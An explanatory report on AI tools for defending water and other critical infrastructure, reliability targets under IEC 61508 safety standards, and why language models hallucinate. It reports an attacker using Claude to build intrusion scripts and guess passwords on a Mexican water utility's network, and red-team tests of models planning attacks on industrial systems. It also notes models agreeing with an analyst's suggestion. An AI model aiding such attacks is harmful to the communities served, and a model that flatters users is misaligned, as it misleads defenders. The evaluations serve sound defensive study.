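# AI for the cyberdefence of critical infrastructure, and whether it is reliable enough for safety-critical engineering

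## Control systems, the attacks on them and the AI tools offered for their defence

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, turbines and circuit breakers. Power grids, waterworks, pipelines and factories depend on it, and an attack on it can cut off supplies or damage machinery as well as leak data. Operators have used statistical models in OT for years. Language models, and software agents built on them, are now offered for nearly every step of cyberdefence, from searching code for flaws to shutting out an intruder. These tools make mistakes, and they would work close to safety functions that engineers expect to fail less than once in every ten times they are needed at the lowest grade of required reliability, and less than once in ten thousand at the highest. The harm a mistake can do depends largely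 on which systems the tool can access.

### A small waterworks

A waterworks for a town of a few thousand people might use one pump to lift water from a well into a treatment building, a dosing pump to add chlorine, and another pump to push the treated water up into a tower. Sensors measure the level in the tower, the pressure in the mains and the chlorine in the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads those sensors and runs the pumps according to a stored program, which starts the pump when the tower falls below a set level and stops it when the tower is full. Homeland Security News Wire's *How Hackers Attack Municipal Water Systems* compares the PLC to a household thermostat. The operator watches the readings on a screen and can send commands back through it.

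The safety instrumented system is separate from all this, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a dangerous condition arises. Here it might be a second chlorine sensor wired to a relay that cuts power to the dosing pump when the chlorine level exceeds a fixed limit, whatever the PLC is doing. The office network, with its email, billing and maintenance records, is ordinary information technology (IT).

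Office and plant networks are supposed to be separate, but links between them, and from both to the outside, have multiplied. The United States has about 152,000 public drinking water systems, according to Homeland Security News Wire, and many have small staffs. A remote connection lets one employee check a distant tank at night or a vendor diagnose a fault without driving out, but it also gives an intruder a way in.

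IT security practices transfer badly to industrial plants. In an office, the priority is usually to keep data secret, and a server can be taken down on a Sunday to install an update. A waterworks has to keep pumping, its controllers may be decades old, and maintenance windows are rare. Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) points out that industrial systems can also react badly to unexpected traffic or commands, so even a failed attack may interrupt operations. Defensive tools carry the same risk, since a network scan that is harmless to office computers might stop an old controller.

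Engineers commonly sort the equipment into layers with the Purdue model, which runs from level 0, the machinery, to level 5, the business network. The table applies the model to the waterworks, using the version in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies.

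| Purdue level | In the waterworks | Usual place for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, pumps, valves | Source of data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC | Small pre-trained models, for example to spot local anomalies |
| 2: local supervision | The operator's screen | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | The archive of past readings | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
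| 4 and 5: business networks | Email, billing, maintenance records | Language models and agents; analysis of plant and office data together |

Predictive models typically run at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. A language model that only reads exported data cannot open a valve, so its errors affect the water only if a person believes them and acts on them. The errors of an agent with a login at level 2 can affect the water directly, unless the system is designed to require a person's approval.

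### Three kinds of tool and five jobs

Vendors use "AI" for products that have little in common. One is the anomaly detector, a statistical or machine-learning model that learns what normal traffic or sensor readings look like and flags whatever departs from them. It does not distinguish attacks from other anomalies, so a burst water main or a new pump may set it off just as an intruder would.

A large language model (LLM) answers a prompt by generating a likely continuation of the text. CISA explains that developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. This complicates testing for engineers used to equipment such as relays, which are expected to respond the same way to the same input. An AI agent connects a model to software tools in a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then chooses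 the next action.

Operators hear these tools proposed for five jobs:

- finding flaws in the software that the plant runs, before an attacker does;
- detecting intrusions in network traffic and sensor readings;
- investigating alerts, which means working out whether a strange login at 3 a.m. was a burglar or the vendor;
- acting on the system, for instance by blocking a connection or isolating a controller;
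- writing control programs and the documents that go with them, including safety documents.

Anomaly detectors do little beyond the second job, while language models and agents are used in all five. These tools are now offered even to quite small operators. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes Daybreak for America, a programme that gives water systems, electricity providers and local governments access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and security services to build the models into their products, so a utility may use one without having chosen it.

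### Counting the errors

A language model can hallucinate, producing output that is plausible and stated as fact but false or unsupported by the input. For example, an alert summary might cite a login that never took place. Three ratios describe the errors of tools that sort events into suspicious and harmless. Suppose a detector at the waterworks examines 10,020 network events, of which 20 belong to an attack (the counts are invented).

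| | Part of an attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool raises a flag | 18 | 100 | 118 |
| Tool stays silent | 2 | 9,900 | 9,902 |
| Total | 20 | 10,000 | 10,020 |

Recall is the share of real cases that the tool flags, here 18 of 20, or 90 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 100 of 10,000, or 1 per cent. Precision is the share of its flags that are right, here only 18 of 118, or about 15 per cent.

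So a vendor could truthfully advertise a detector that catches nine in ten attack events and wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless ones, yet about 85 of every 100 flags would be false because attacks are so rare. With two attack events instead of 20 and the same error rates, fewer than 2 per cent of flags would be correct. Any claim about a detector's accuracy is hard to judge without knowing how many harmless events it will process for each attack.

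### Three recent cases

Operators still have reasons to want help. Between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and, in January, into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's materials and asked Dragos, which sells OT security products, to examine the part concerning the water utility. Dragos' first-hand report, *AI in the Breach*, describes its analysis of more than 350 artefacts, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts. The attacker had used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data.

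The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. While mapping the office network, Claude found a server that links plant data to the office, classed it as a valuable target and tried a long list of likely passwords on its login page. None worked, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the control system. It also found no new technique against industrial equipment. With Claude, however, the attacker had working tools in hours rather than the days or weeks such development traditionally takes, and needed little knowledge of waterworks. Dragos concludes that operators need monitoring inside their plant networks as well as barriers around them. Dragos sells such monitoring, which is a reason to read its recommendation with some care.

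In August 2026, the US National Security Agency and four other federal agencies issued an advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, warning that attackers were using AI to write scripts against a widely used family of Siemens controllers. The attackers disguised the scripts as ordinary monitoring tools and looked for controllers exposed to the internet. The agencies describe this as reconnaissance and preparation, and list disruption and damage as possible consequences. They also say that AI dramatically reduces the expertise and time such scripts require. The targeted models include Siemens' safety controllers, which may run safety instrumented systems. If the waterworks ran its pump control and its chlorine cut-off on controllers of this family, reachable by the same route, an intruder might gain access to both.

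The case with the most visible effects shows the least sign of AI. On 26 and 27 July 2026 attackers hit the control equipment of more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Stengle and Tucker (2026) explain in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant* that the state's IT agency counted a system as "impacted" when investigators confirmed malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the water stopped. In Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, the attackers shut down the controls of the well and the treatment plant, and for a time the city had only the water in its tower. Staff isolated the affected system, restored a backup and restarted the plant within 90 minutes, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*; the tower usually holds about two days' supply. Plymouth, a much larger city, disconnected compromised controllers at two water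 towers and 14 sewage lift stations and ran them by hand.

*Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an FBI notice of 30 July, describes similar attacks elsewhere. The FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) counted affected utilities in at least seven states. The attackers reached internet-facing controllers from another manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, and changed their addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer monitor their equipment and in some cases could not control it. Some utilities reported flooding or a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The damage depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Outside contractors had given several victims similar network set-ups, which may have let the attackers repeat a successful attack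 at many sites.

US intelligence agencies think Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attack, according to officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), though at the end of July the FBI had not publicly named anyone. The FBI's notice does not mention AI, and the attack as the bureau describes it would not have required any, although Axios covered the summer's attacks under the headline *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026).

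### The Frenos test of attack planning

Frenos, a company that sells simulated security testing for OT (CIO Influence, *Frenos Launches Industry’s First IT/OT Cybersecurity Intelligence Catalog*), tried to measure what AI could enable attackers to do, rather than what they have done with it so far. It tested ten models: six frontier models, two American models with openly available weights and two foreign ones (Key4biz, *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche*). The researchers gave each model a description of the target, a starting point inside the network, the possible actions and a goal. The model had to order the actions to reach the goal, and the researchers checked in a simulator whether the plan would have worked.

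Of the 16,980 tests reported in Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*, 13,884 were small decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan and 576 were simulated runs. Three frontier models succeeded in 92.9, 91.9 and 89.5 per cent of their attempts at a complete plan. The other three succeeded in 31.9, 18.8 and 17.9 per cent, the best foreign open-weight model in 36.2 per cent and the best American one in 5.2 per cent.

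The "90 per cent" in the headlines therefore applies to three of the ten models, on a planning exercise in which the researchers had already done the hardest preliminary steps, finding a target and getting in. Frenos reports that models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have, and that the test does not show that a model can find or attack a real plant without human direction. Frenos has not named the models, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test on the same ones. This is a real weakness because Frenos uses such threats to sell a product.

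Frenos distinguishes coverage, the share of attack paths that a model solved at least once, from consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. An attacker can often tolerate poor consistency, because one success is enough and a failed plan does the attacker little harm until someone tries it on live equipment. But a defender who lets a model isolate a controller needs that particular decision to be right.

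*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) rather than a vendor, tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated attacks, one of 32 steps on a corporate network and one of seven steps on an industrial control system. The models had to carry out the steps as well as plan them. Performance rose steadily each time the computing power available for a run was multiplied, and showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker with more money can therefore get further with the same model, and any measured limit applies only to the computing power used in the test.

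### Default passwords and exposed devices

Many of the recorded attacks did not require an advanced attacker. The blogger Hammer has collected the official findings on American utilities. In November 2023 intruders took over an internet-connected controller that still had its factory password, at a booster station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. CISA and its partners then counted at least 75 compromised controllers of that make in the country, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems. In January 2024, according to the US Treasury, attackers guessed the password of a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a storage tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes. The EPA reported in May 2024 that over 70 per cent of the water systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic cybersecurity requirements. Its examples included default passwords, one login shared by all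 staff, and accounts that former employees could still use.

The remedies are simple too. In their July notice, the FBI and the EPA tell utilities to take controllers off the public internet, set strong passwords, turn the controller's physical key switch to block program changes, check the running program against a known good copy, and practise operating by hand. The August advisory on Siemens controllers adds an inventory, updates and monitoring. Of these measures, only monitoring is an obvious job for AI. The NSA and its partners advise operators to establish a baseline of legitimate behaviour and raise an alert when something deviates from it, which is essentially what an anomaly detector does.

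The security company Tenable, quoted in Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026), says that small utilities typically have no dedicated OT security staff and little money for a thorough redesign. A language model could help a two-person crew read an advisory or draft an equipment list, but someone would still have to go to the pump house and unplug the modem. US agencies had been warning about attacks on internet-connected controllers since April 2026, in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), and they updated that warning on 22 July, four days before the Minnesota attacks began.

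## How reliable a safety function must be, and how that is shown

Engineers call the chlorine cut-off at the waterworks a trip. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how to decide how often a trip may fail. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries and chemical works. Both deal with functional safety. *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (Belliardi, 2026) defines this as the part of safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs.

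### From a hazard to a number

The engineer starts from the hazard, here drinking water with a dangerous amount of chlorine in it. A fault in the PLC, a mistyped dose or an intruder could each cause it. Suppose that without a trip these causes together would produce an overdose once in five years, a demand rate of 0.2 a year. Suppose also that the utility and its regulator will accept an overdose reaching customers no more than once in 1,000 years, a tolerable frequency of 0.001 a year. Dividing the tolerable frequency by the demand rate gives the highest acceptable probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the trip fails when a demand arises:

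required PFD = 0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005

The trip may therefore fail on at most one demand in 200.

Other protections can make the target for the trip less strict. Suppose an alarm prompts the operator to stop the pump in time nine times out of ten. Only 0.02 demands a year would then reach the trip, and a PFD of 0.05 would be enough. The engineer can count the alarm in this way only if the alarm and the trip do not fail together, as they would if both read the same faulty sensor.

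The demand rate is hard to estimate when intruders contribute to it. Maintenance records give some evidence about PLC faults, but attacks do not arrive at a steady rate. If attacks like those in Minnesota raised the rate to one demand a year, the same tolerable frequency would require a PFD of 0.001. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 1*, the British Standards Institution's page on a draft new edition of IEC 61508, engineers must consider malicious and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards. The draft does not specify countermeasures, and it leaves the choice of target to people who know the sector and the application.

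IEC 61508 groups the targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The chlorine trip, at 0.005, needs SIL 2. With the alarm in place, it would need only SIL 1. The low-demand column applies to functions with at most one demand a year. A function that works continuously, such as one that holds the dose within safe limits, has no separate demands to count, so engineers measure dangerous failures per hour instead. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour means one dangerous failure in about 11 years, and 10⁻⁹ means one in about 114,000 years.

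A SIL describes a whole safety function, in this case the sensor, the relay and the switch that cuts the power. According to the BSI page, a manufacturer can apply the standard to a component, but this does not give the component a final SIL. A vendor who offers a "SIL 2 model" is therefore leaving out the sensor that feeds the model and the switch that acts on its output.

### Counting tests without a failure

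For hardware, engineers can work largely from measured failure rates. A relay may stick closed without anyone noticing until the next test. If staff test it once a year, a stuck relay goes unnoticed for half a year on average. If relays stick at a rate of 0.004 a year, the average PFD is about 0.004 × ½ = 0.002. The engineer adds similar figures for the sensor and the power switch and compares the total with 0.005.

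Software does not wear out, so no such rate exists for it. An assessor can instead present the system with many test demands and count the failures. If the true probability of failure is p and the demands are independent, the chance of passing n demands in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The assessor wants a system as bad as p to have only a small chance of getting through. For a confidence level C, that chance must be no more than 1 − C:

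(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the smallest sufficient number of tests:

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

At 95 per cent confidence and p = 0.005, n is 597.7, so the trip must pass 598 demands without a failure. For p = 0.001 it must pass about 3,000. At this confidence level, n is close to 3 divided by p. At one real demand every five years, 598 demands would take almost 3,000 years, so the tests have to simulate them.

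If the trip fails once during the 598 tests, the data support only a PFD of about 0.0079, which is still within SIL 2 but misses the plant's target of 0.005. A test plan that allows one failure from the start needs 947 demands. The assessor has to choose the plan beforehand, because someone who planned for 598, saw one failure and carried on to 947 would accept a system exactly at the limit about 7.6 per cent of the time, rather than 5 per cent. If the engineers correct the software after the failure, they have a different program, and the earlier successes no longer count directly towards the claim.

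The next table shows how much failure-free testing would support the least demanding end of each level at 95 per cent confidence.

| Level | Low demand: test demands | Continuous: test hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A laboratory can run 30,000 simulated demands, but the figures in the right-hand column soon become too large to test, even with many copies running side by side. Two papers from 1993 explain why no statistical refinement solves the problem. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, considers systems such as flight controls, with targets around 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Showing that rate by testing takes about 3 billion failure-free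 hours, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. Butler and Finelli also considered having several teams write the program separately and letting the versions vote. They argued that multiplying the versions' individual failure probabilities to reach the target is valid only if the versions fail independently, and that confirming this would take as much testing as the original claim.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit by another route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for t hours without failure, and the assessor started with no useful knowledge of its failure rate, the chance that it will survive another s hours is t ÷ (t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore one half. Strong confidence in a much longer period has to come from other evidence, such as the quality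 of the design process, experience with earlier products or mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini found all of these useful but too weak to close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

Neither paper rules out using tests to show that a function meets a target like the chlorine trip's. Six hundred good tests take a few days. At this level, the hard part is showing that the tests resemble the demands the plant will face, and a trained model makes that harder.

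### Failures that come from the design

Unlike a relay, which may fail because a contact has worn out, a program fails because of a mistake in its design or specification, and it fails again whenever the same conditions recur. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure. If a programmer enters the chlorine limit in the wrong unit, the trip will fail to respond to the same overdose every time at every site that runs the program. Adding a second copy of the program will not help, because it will contain the same error.

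Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that the hardware methods therefore do not suit software. She says that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help engineers find the design flaws that cause the failures. She considers the methods even less suitable for machine learning, because the models are large and their behaviour varies.

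Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, agrees that software fails systematically but still gives its failures a probability. A fixed program may respond to a given input in the same way every time, yet an assessor does not know which inputs trigger a failure or which of them the plant will produce next. On this view the PFD is the total frequency of the demands on which the system fails:

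PFD = sum over all demands of (how often the demand occurs × 1 if the system fails on it, 0 if it does not)

If a model's answers vary from one run to the next, its probability of failure on a given input can lie between 0 and 1. Khlaaf's objection is convincing against borrowing failure rates from hardware. It is weaker against estimating reliability from a sample of demands, because the uncertainty then comes from the plant as well as the program. Ladkin (2024), in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, calls statistical evaluation of safety-related software controversial.

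### What a 5 per cent error rate is worth

Suppose a language model gets 5 per cent of its test cases wrong. This error rate falls numerically in SIL 1 and equals the 0.05 that the chlorine trip needs once the alarm is in place. A run of 59 correct answers would show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the error rate is no higher than this. The comparison holds if each test case is a demand on a safety function, each error is a dangerous failure, and each kind of case is as common in the test as it will be at the plant. Ordinary tests of models meet few of these conditions.

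For an intrusion detector, a demand is an attack and a dangerous failure is a missed attack, so the counterpart of the PFD is 1 minus recall. False alarms correspond to trips that stop the pump for no reason. They are a nuisance and sometimes a hazard, but they do not count towards the PFD. The invented detector with 90 per cent recall missed 2 of 20 attack events, a rate of 0.1, which is just outside SIL 1. With so few events, the true rate could be as high as 0.28 at 95 per cent confidence. Even this is optimistic, because it treats the events as independent when all 20 belonged to a single attack.

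Zhao warns that 2,000 responses may contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials when they share users, incidents or earlier turns of a conversation. For example, if a vendor writes ten versions of each of 60 scenarios and the model handles all versions of a scenario alike, the vendor has 60 tests rather than 600. A perfect score then supports a PFD of about 0.05 instead of 0.005.

Rewording a prompt can also change a language model's accuracy. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues, who changed the format of prompts without changing their meaning and saw the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differ by up to 76 percentage points. Unlike with a relay, the phrasing of an operator's request is therefore part of the demand, so the test has to include the variants that staff will really use, in about the right proportions.

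The mix of tasks can change the result just as much. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 per cent on another. The model would make errors on about 13 per cent of questions for a user whose work was nine-tenths the first kind, and on about 41 per cent if the proportions were reversed. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how the model would perform at a particular utility until someone has compared the test questions with the utility's own alerts, manuals and equipment.

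Many tests deliberately use hard cases, which helps to find faults but is a poor way to estimate how often they cause failures in use. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. So a vendor who reports that its testers found and fixed 100 flaws has not shown that the product fails noticeably less often for its operators.

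Updates also make reliability harder to show, because a test result applies only to the configuration tested. For a language model service, that configuration includes the model, the instructions the vendor adds, the documents the model can look up and the filters around it. Any of these may change, sometimes without the customer's involvement. Zhao cites Chen and colleagues, who found substantial differences in behaviour between versions of ChatGPT only months apart. If a vendor replaces the model after 500 successful tests, those tests don't count towards the new version unless someone can justify carrying over some of the old evidence.

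Zhao's argument does not cover attackers, and he says that reliability claims cannot replace a separate security argument. The PFD formula shows why. A model that fails on 5 of 100 equally common inputs has a PFD of 0.05, but an intruder who discovers one of those five can send it every time, and the model will then fail on every demand the intruder makes. A mechanical relay offers far less scope for this because the intruder cannot choose when its contacts stick. A cyberdefence tool will routinely receive inputs chosen by attackers, so an average over past traffic will understate the risk.

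An operator can still ask for a properly framed reliability claim. In Zhao's example, a customer accepts a given version of a customer-support model for billing disputes only if, at 95 per cent confidence, serious failures affect fewer than 2.5 per cent of conversations, a hypothetical threshold. The claim specifies the users it covers, the period in which it is valid and the changes that would require a new assessment. A utility could write the same kind of claim for a tool that investigates alerts, counting the dismissal of a real intrusion as a serious failure. To meet the same threshold at the same confidence, it would need to test the tool on 119 independent, realistic intrusions with none missed. Few utilities have records of that many, so the evidence would depend on how realistic the simulated intrusions were.

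### Evidence about how the software was made

Because tests cannot catch every design mistake, IEC 61508 also requires evidence about the development process. The 2025 draft of Part 3, which covers software (IEC, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*), sets requirements for specifying the safety function, designing and coding the software, testing modules separately and together, verifying each step and controlling later changes. It also covers developers' tools. According to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems. Part 3*, the prescribed techniques become stricter as the required systematic capability rises, which is a grade of confidence that the software is free of dangerous design faults. A SIL 2 claim therefore needs both an adequate PFD and a development process fit for SIL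 2, and good test results do not make up for a missing specification.

For the program in a PLC, this is laborious but straightforward. The specification requires the pump to stop above a certain chlorine level. A reviewer can find the line of code that compares the reading with the limit, check it, and test it with readings just below and just above the limit.

A neural network trained on years of plant readings has no such line. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and the developers may never have written down the rule they wanted it to learn. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), lists the resulting problems for verification, including the lack of a specification written in advance, the difficulty of separating one behaviour from the rest, limited test coverage, unpredictability, and drift over time. According to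 the report, engineers may still be able to show that a model is compatible with functional safety if a known scientific relationship connects its inputs with its output. A simple formula that predicts the chlorine level from flow and dose might qualify, but compatibility is much harder to show for a large network that has found patterns nobody can explain.

Machine learning has equivalents for some of the missing evidence. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023) discusses acceptance criteria for a neural network, including a definition of a correct output, the range of inputs the evaluation covers and a way to decide when verification is complete. In the chlorine example, developers would have to decide whether the training data include burst mains, failed sensors and summer algae, and what the network should do in each case. Records of these criteria and decisions would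 let an assessor judge the data and the tests, but would not show why the network behaves as it does.

Mistakes are also harder to correct in machine learning. Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee for industrial automation but giving his own views, points out that incidents involving machine learning may not be reproducible. Developers may have to retrain the whole model rather than patch one component. If they retrain a network to handle an overdose it missed, they cannot easily tell what else has changed and have to repeat much of the testing, whereas a programmer who finds a wrong unit in ordinary code can change one line and show what else it affects.

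### What the standards provide for AI

The current edition of IEC 61508, the second, dates from 2010. It recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. TR 5469, published in January 2024 and also still current, contains only guidance. Ladkin explains that a technical report of this kind imposes no requirements, although courts may take it as a sign of what the profession considers good practice.

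Two pieces of work under way would go further. One is TS 22440, a three-part technical specification covering requirements, guidance and examples. *Artificial intelligence*, the entry for the first part from the German standards body DIN, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, a safety function without AI that keeps an AI system safe, and AI as a tool for designing and checking safety functions. Belliardi listed all three parts as unfinished in May 2026. Comments on the draft of the third part had closed on 11 April, according to the ISO/IEC catalogue entry.

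The other is the third edition of IEC 61508. The committee registered the final text of the software part for approval on 1 June 2026. The IEC (2026) catalogue lists 13 November 2026 as the closing date for voting on Part 1. The 61508 Association expects the new edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*).

The new edition sorts AI software into technology classes. Class I is software that engineers can develop and check with the existing functional-safety methods. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no sufficient set of methods is known. In the draft of Part 1 that BSI released for comment in 2025, the standard applies on its own to class I, and together with the requirements of TS 22440 to class II. The draft makes no such provision for class III. The corresponding clause in BSI's draft of Part 3 names all three classes, but its meaning is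 unclear because words are missing.

A utility that orders a safety system in late 2026 therefore has the 2010 edition, a guidance report and two sets of drafts. It can use the drafts to question a vendor, but it cannot accept a certificate of conformity with TS 22440, because that specification is not finished.

### Whether AI can carry the safety claim

Ladkin (2025) reports in *AI Hallucination Cases* that none of the people he knows who are working on the third edition of IEC 61508 see any way for a deep neural network to meet the standard's software requirements. He is equally sceptical of ordinary program code written by a language model. The software part of the standard contains more than 50 documentation requirements, and he thinks nobody would accept a model's own claim to have fulfilled them. Ladkin leads an IEC group on mathematical methods for safety software, so he is well placed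 to know what his colleagues think. But this is one expert's account of their opinion, in a message to a mailing list, and the draft provision for class II suggests that the committees do see a route for some kinds of AI.

Ladkin does not rule out every use either. The same message describes TS 22440 as work on encapsulated neural networks, in which other parts of the system limit what the network can do. The more favourable view builds on this idea and holds that engineers may use AI in a hazardous process as long as the safety claim rests on a conventional function. For example, an AI program could adjust the chlorine dose from hour to hour to save chemicals, while the hard-wired trip, with its own sensor, stays in place. The engineer would show that the trip meets SIL 2 and make no safety claim for the AI.

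This arrangement still limits how often the AI may make serious dosing errors, because each one is a demand on the trip. If the AI raised the demand rate from 0.2 to 1 a year, a trip with a PFD of 0.005 would let through 0.005 overdoses a year, five times the tolerable frequency. The engineer cannot solve this by assuming that the AI is very reliable, because IEC 61511 does not allow an ordinary control system that does not meet the safety standard to be credited with fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, or about one in 11 years. To claim a lower rate, the engineer must treat the control system as a safety system, which has to meet the requirements that Ladkin says a neural network cannot meet.

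The AI also must not be able to change or disable the trip. If the dosing program can change the trip's limit, or an AI agent that defends the network can log in to the controller that runs the trip, one bad decision could both cause an overdose and disable the trip that should prevent it. A runtime guard, a simple and separately verified check that blocks commands outside fixed limits, applies the same principle to an agent's actions.

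Operators also have to leave the conventional protection switched on. Ladkin recalls the experimental Uber car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's sensors had detected her as an obstacle, but the software kept reclassifying her in the last five seconds. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic braking, but Uber had disabled it in favour of a system that braked only a fraction of a second before the collision. A waterworks might similarly be tempted to disable a trip that kept interrupting an AI program that seemed to be running the dosing well.

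Refusing AI may also be unsafe. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, a contributor to a safety-engineering mailing list imagines having to defend a decision not to use AI after an accident that it would have prevented. At the waterworks, an anomaly detector might detect a slowly failing chlorine sensor weeks before the trip was needed. The utility could benefit from such warnings without relying on them by leaving the trip's target at 0.005.

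Many of the cyberdefence tools on offer would work outside any formal safety claim. The contributor mentions the opinion that measures which reduce risk by less than SIL 1 should not face strict rules, but would still ask their developers for managed requirements, version control and solid proof that the concept works. A small utility could ask the vendor of an alert-investigation tool for the same three things.

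## How often language models are wrong, and why

If the operator of the waterworks asks a language model which firmware version fixes a known flaw in the well's PLC, the model may give a version number that the manufacturer never issued, as confidently as it would give a correct one. Such errors come largely from how developers train and grade language models. Knowing the causes helps a utility predict which questions are risky and interpret published error rates.

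### How a false answer arises

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the probability of a sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Training raises the probability of sentences like those in the collection. The model therefore predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts, as *A practical risk framework for large language model use* explains.

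The training text gives the capital of France many times, so the model assigns the right continuation by far the highest probability. A particular firmware version may appear in one bulletin or in none. But the model was trained on many version numbers that follow similar words, so it spreads its probability over numbers of the right form and answers with one of them.

In the second stage, post-training, developers train the model to follow instructions and give helpful answers, typically using people's ratings. This reduces false statements but also makes models more likely to agree with their users. If an analyst asks a model to confirm that a 3 a.m. login came from a vendor, the model may say yes only because the analyst suggested it.

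### Which facts go wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) work out which errors to expect after pretraining. They compare generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test pile of statements. Half are valid and come from the same source as the training text, and half are false and come at random from all plausible falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile if the tester accepts each statement to which the model gives a probability above a fixed threshold, 1 divided by the number of plausible falsehoods. The share of the pile that ends up on the wrong side is the misclassification rate. Kalai and colleagues prove that

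share of generated statements that are false ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V ÷ E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of plausible false ones. δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements and their true share of the text. Pretraining tends to make this gap small.

The factor of 2 arises because each falsehood makes up 1/(2E) of the pile, while a falsehood that passes the threshold has a probability above 1/E in the model's output, which is more than twice as much. Valid statements below the threshold matter too, because if δ is small, the model gives everything below the threshold about the right total probability, and any of it that doesn't go to valid statements goes to false ones.

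A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V ÷ E is about 0.005. If the model sorts 10 per cent of the pile wrongly and δ is negligible, at least 19 per cent of its responses about birthdays will be false.

Language models rarely misclassify spellings, because spelling follows patterns they can learn, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. For these, Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Much of what a waterworks would ask about, such as the network address of a controller or last year's change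 to a pump setting, is at least as rare, and most of it was probably never in the training text.

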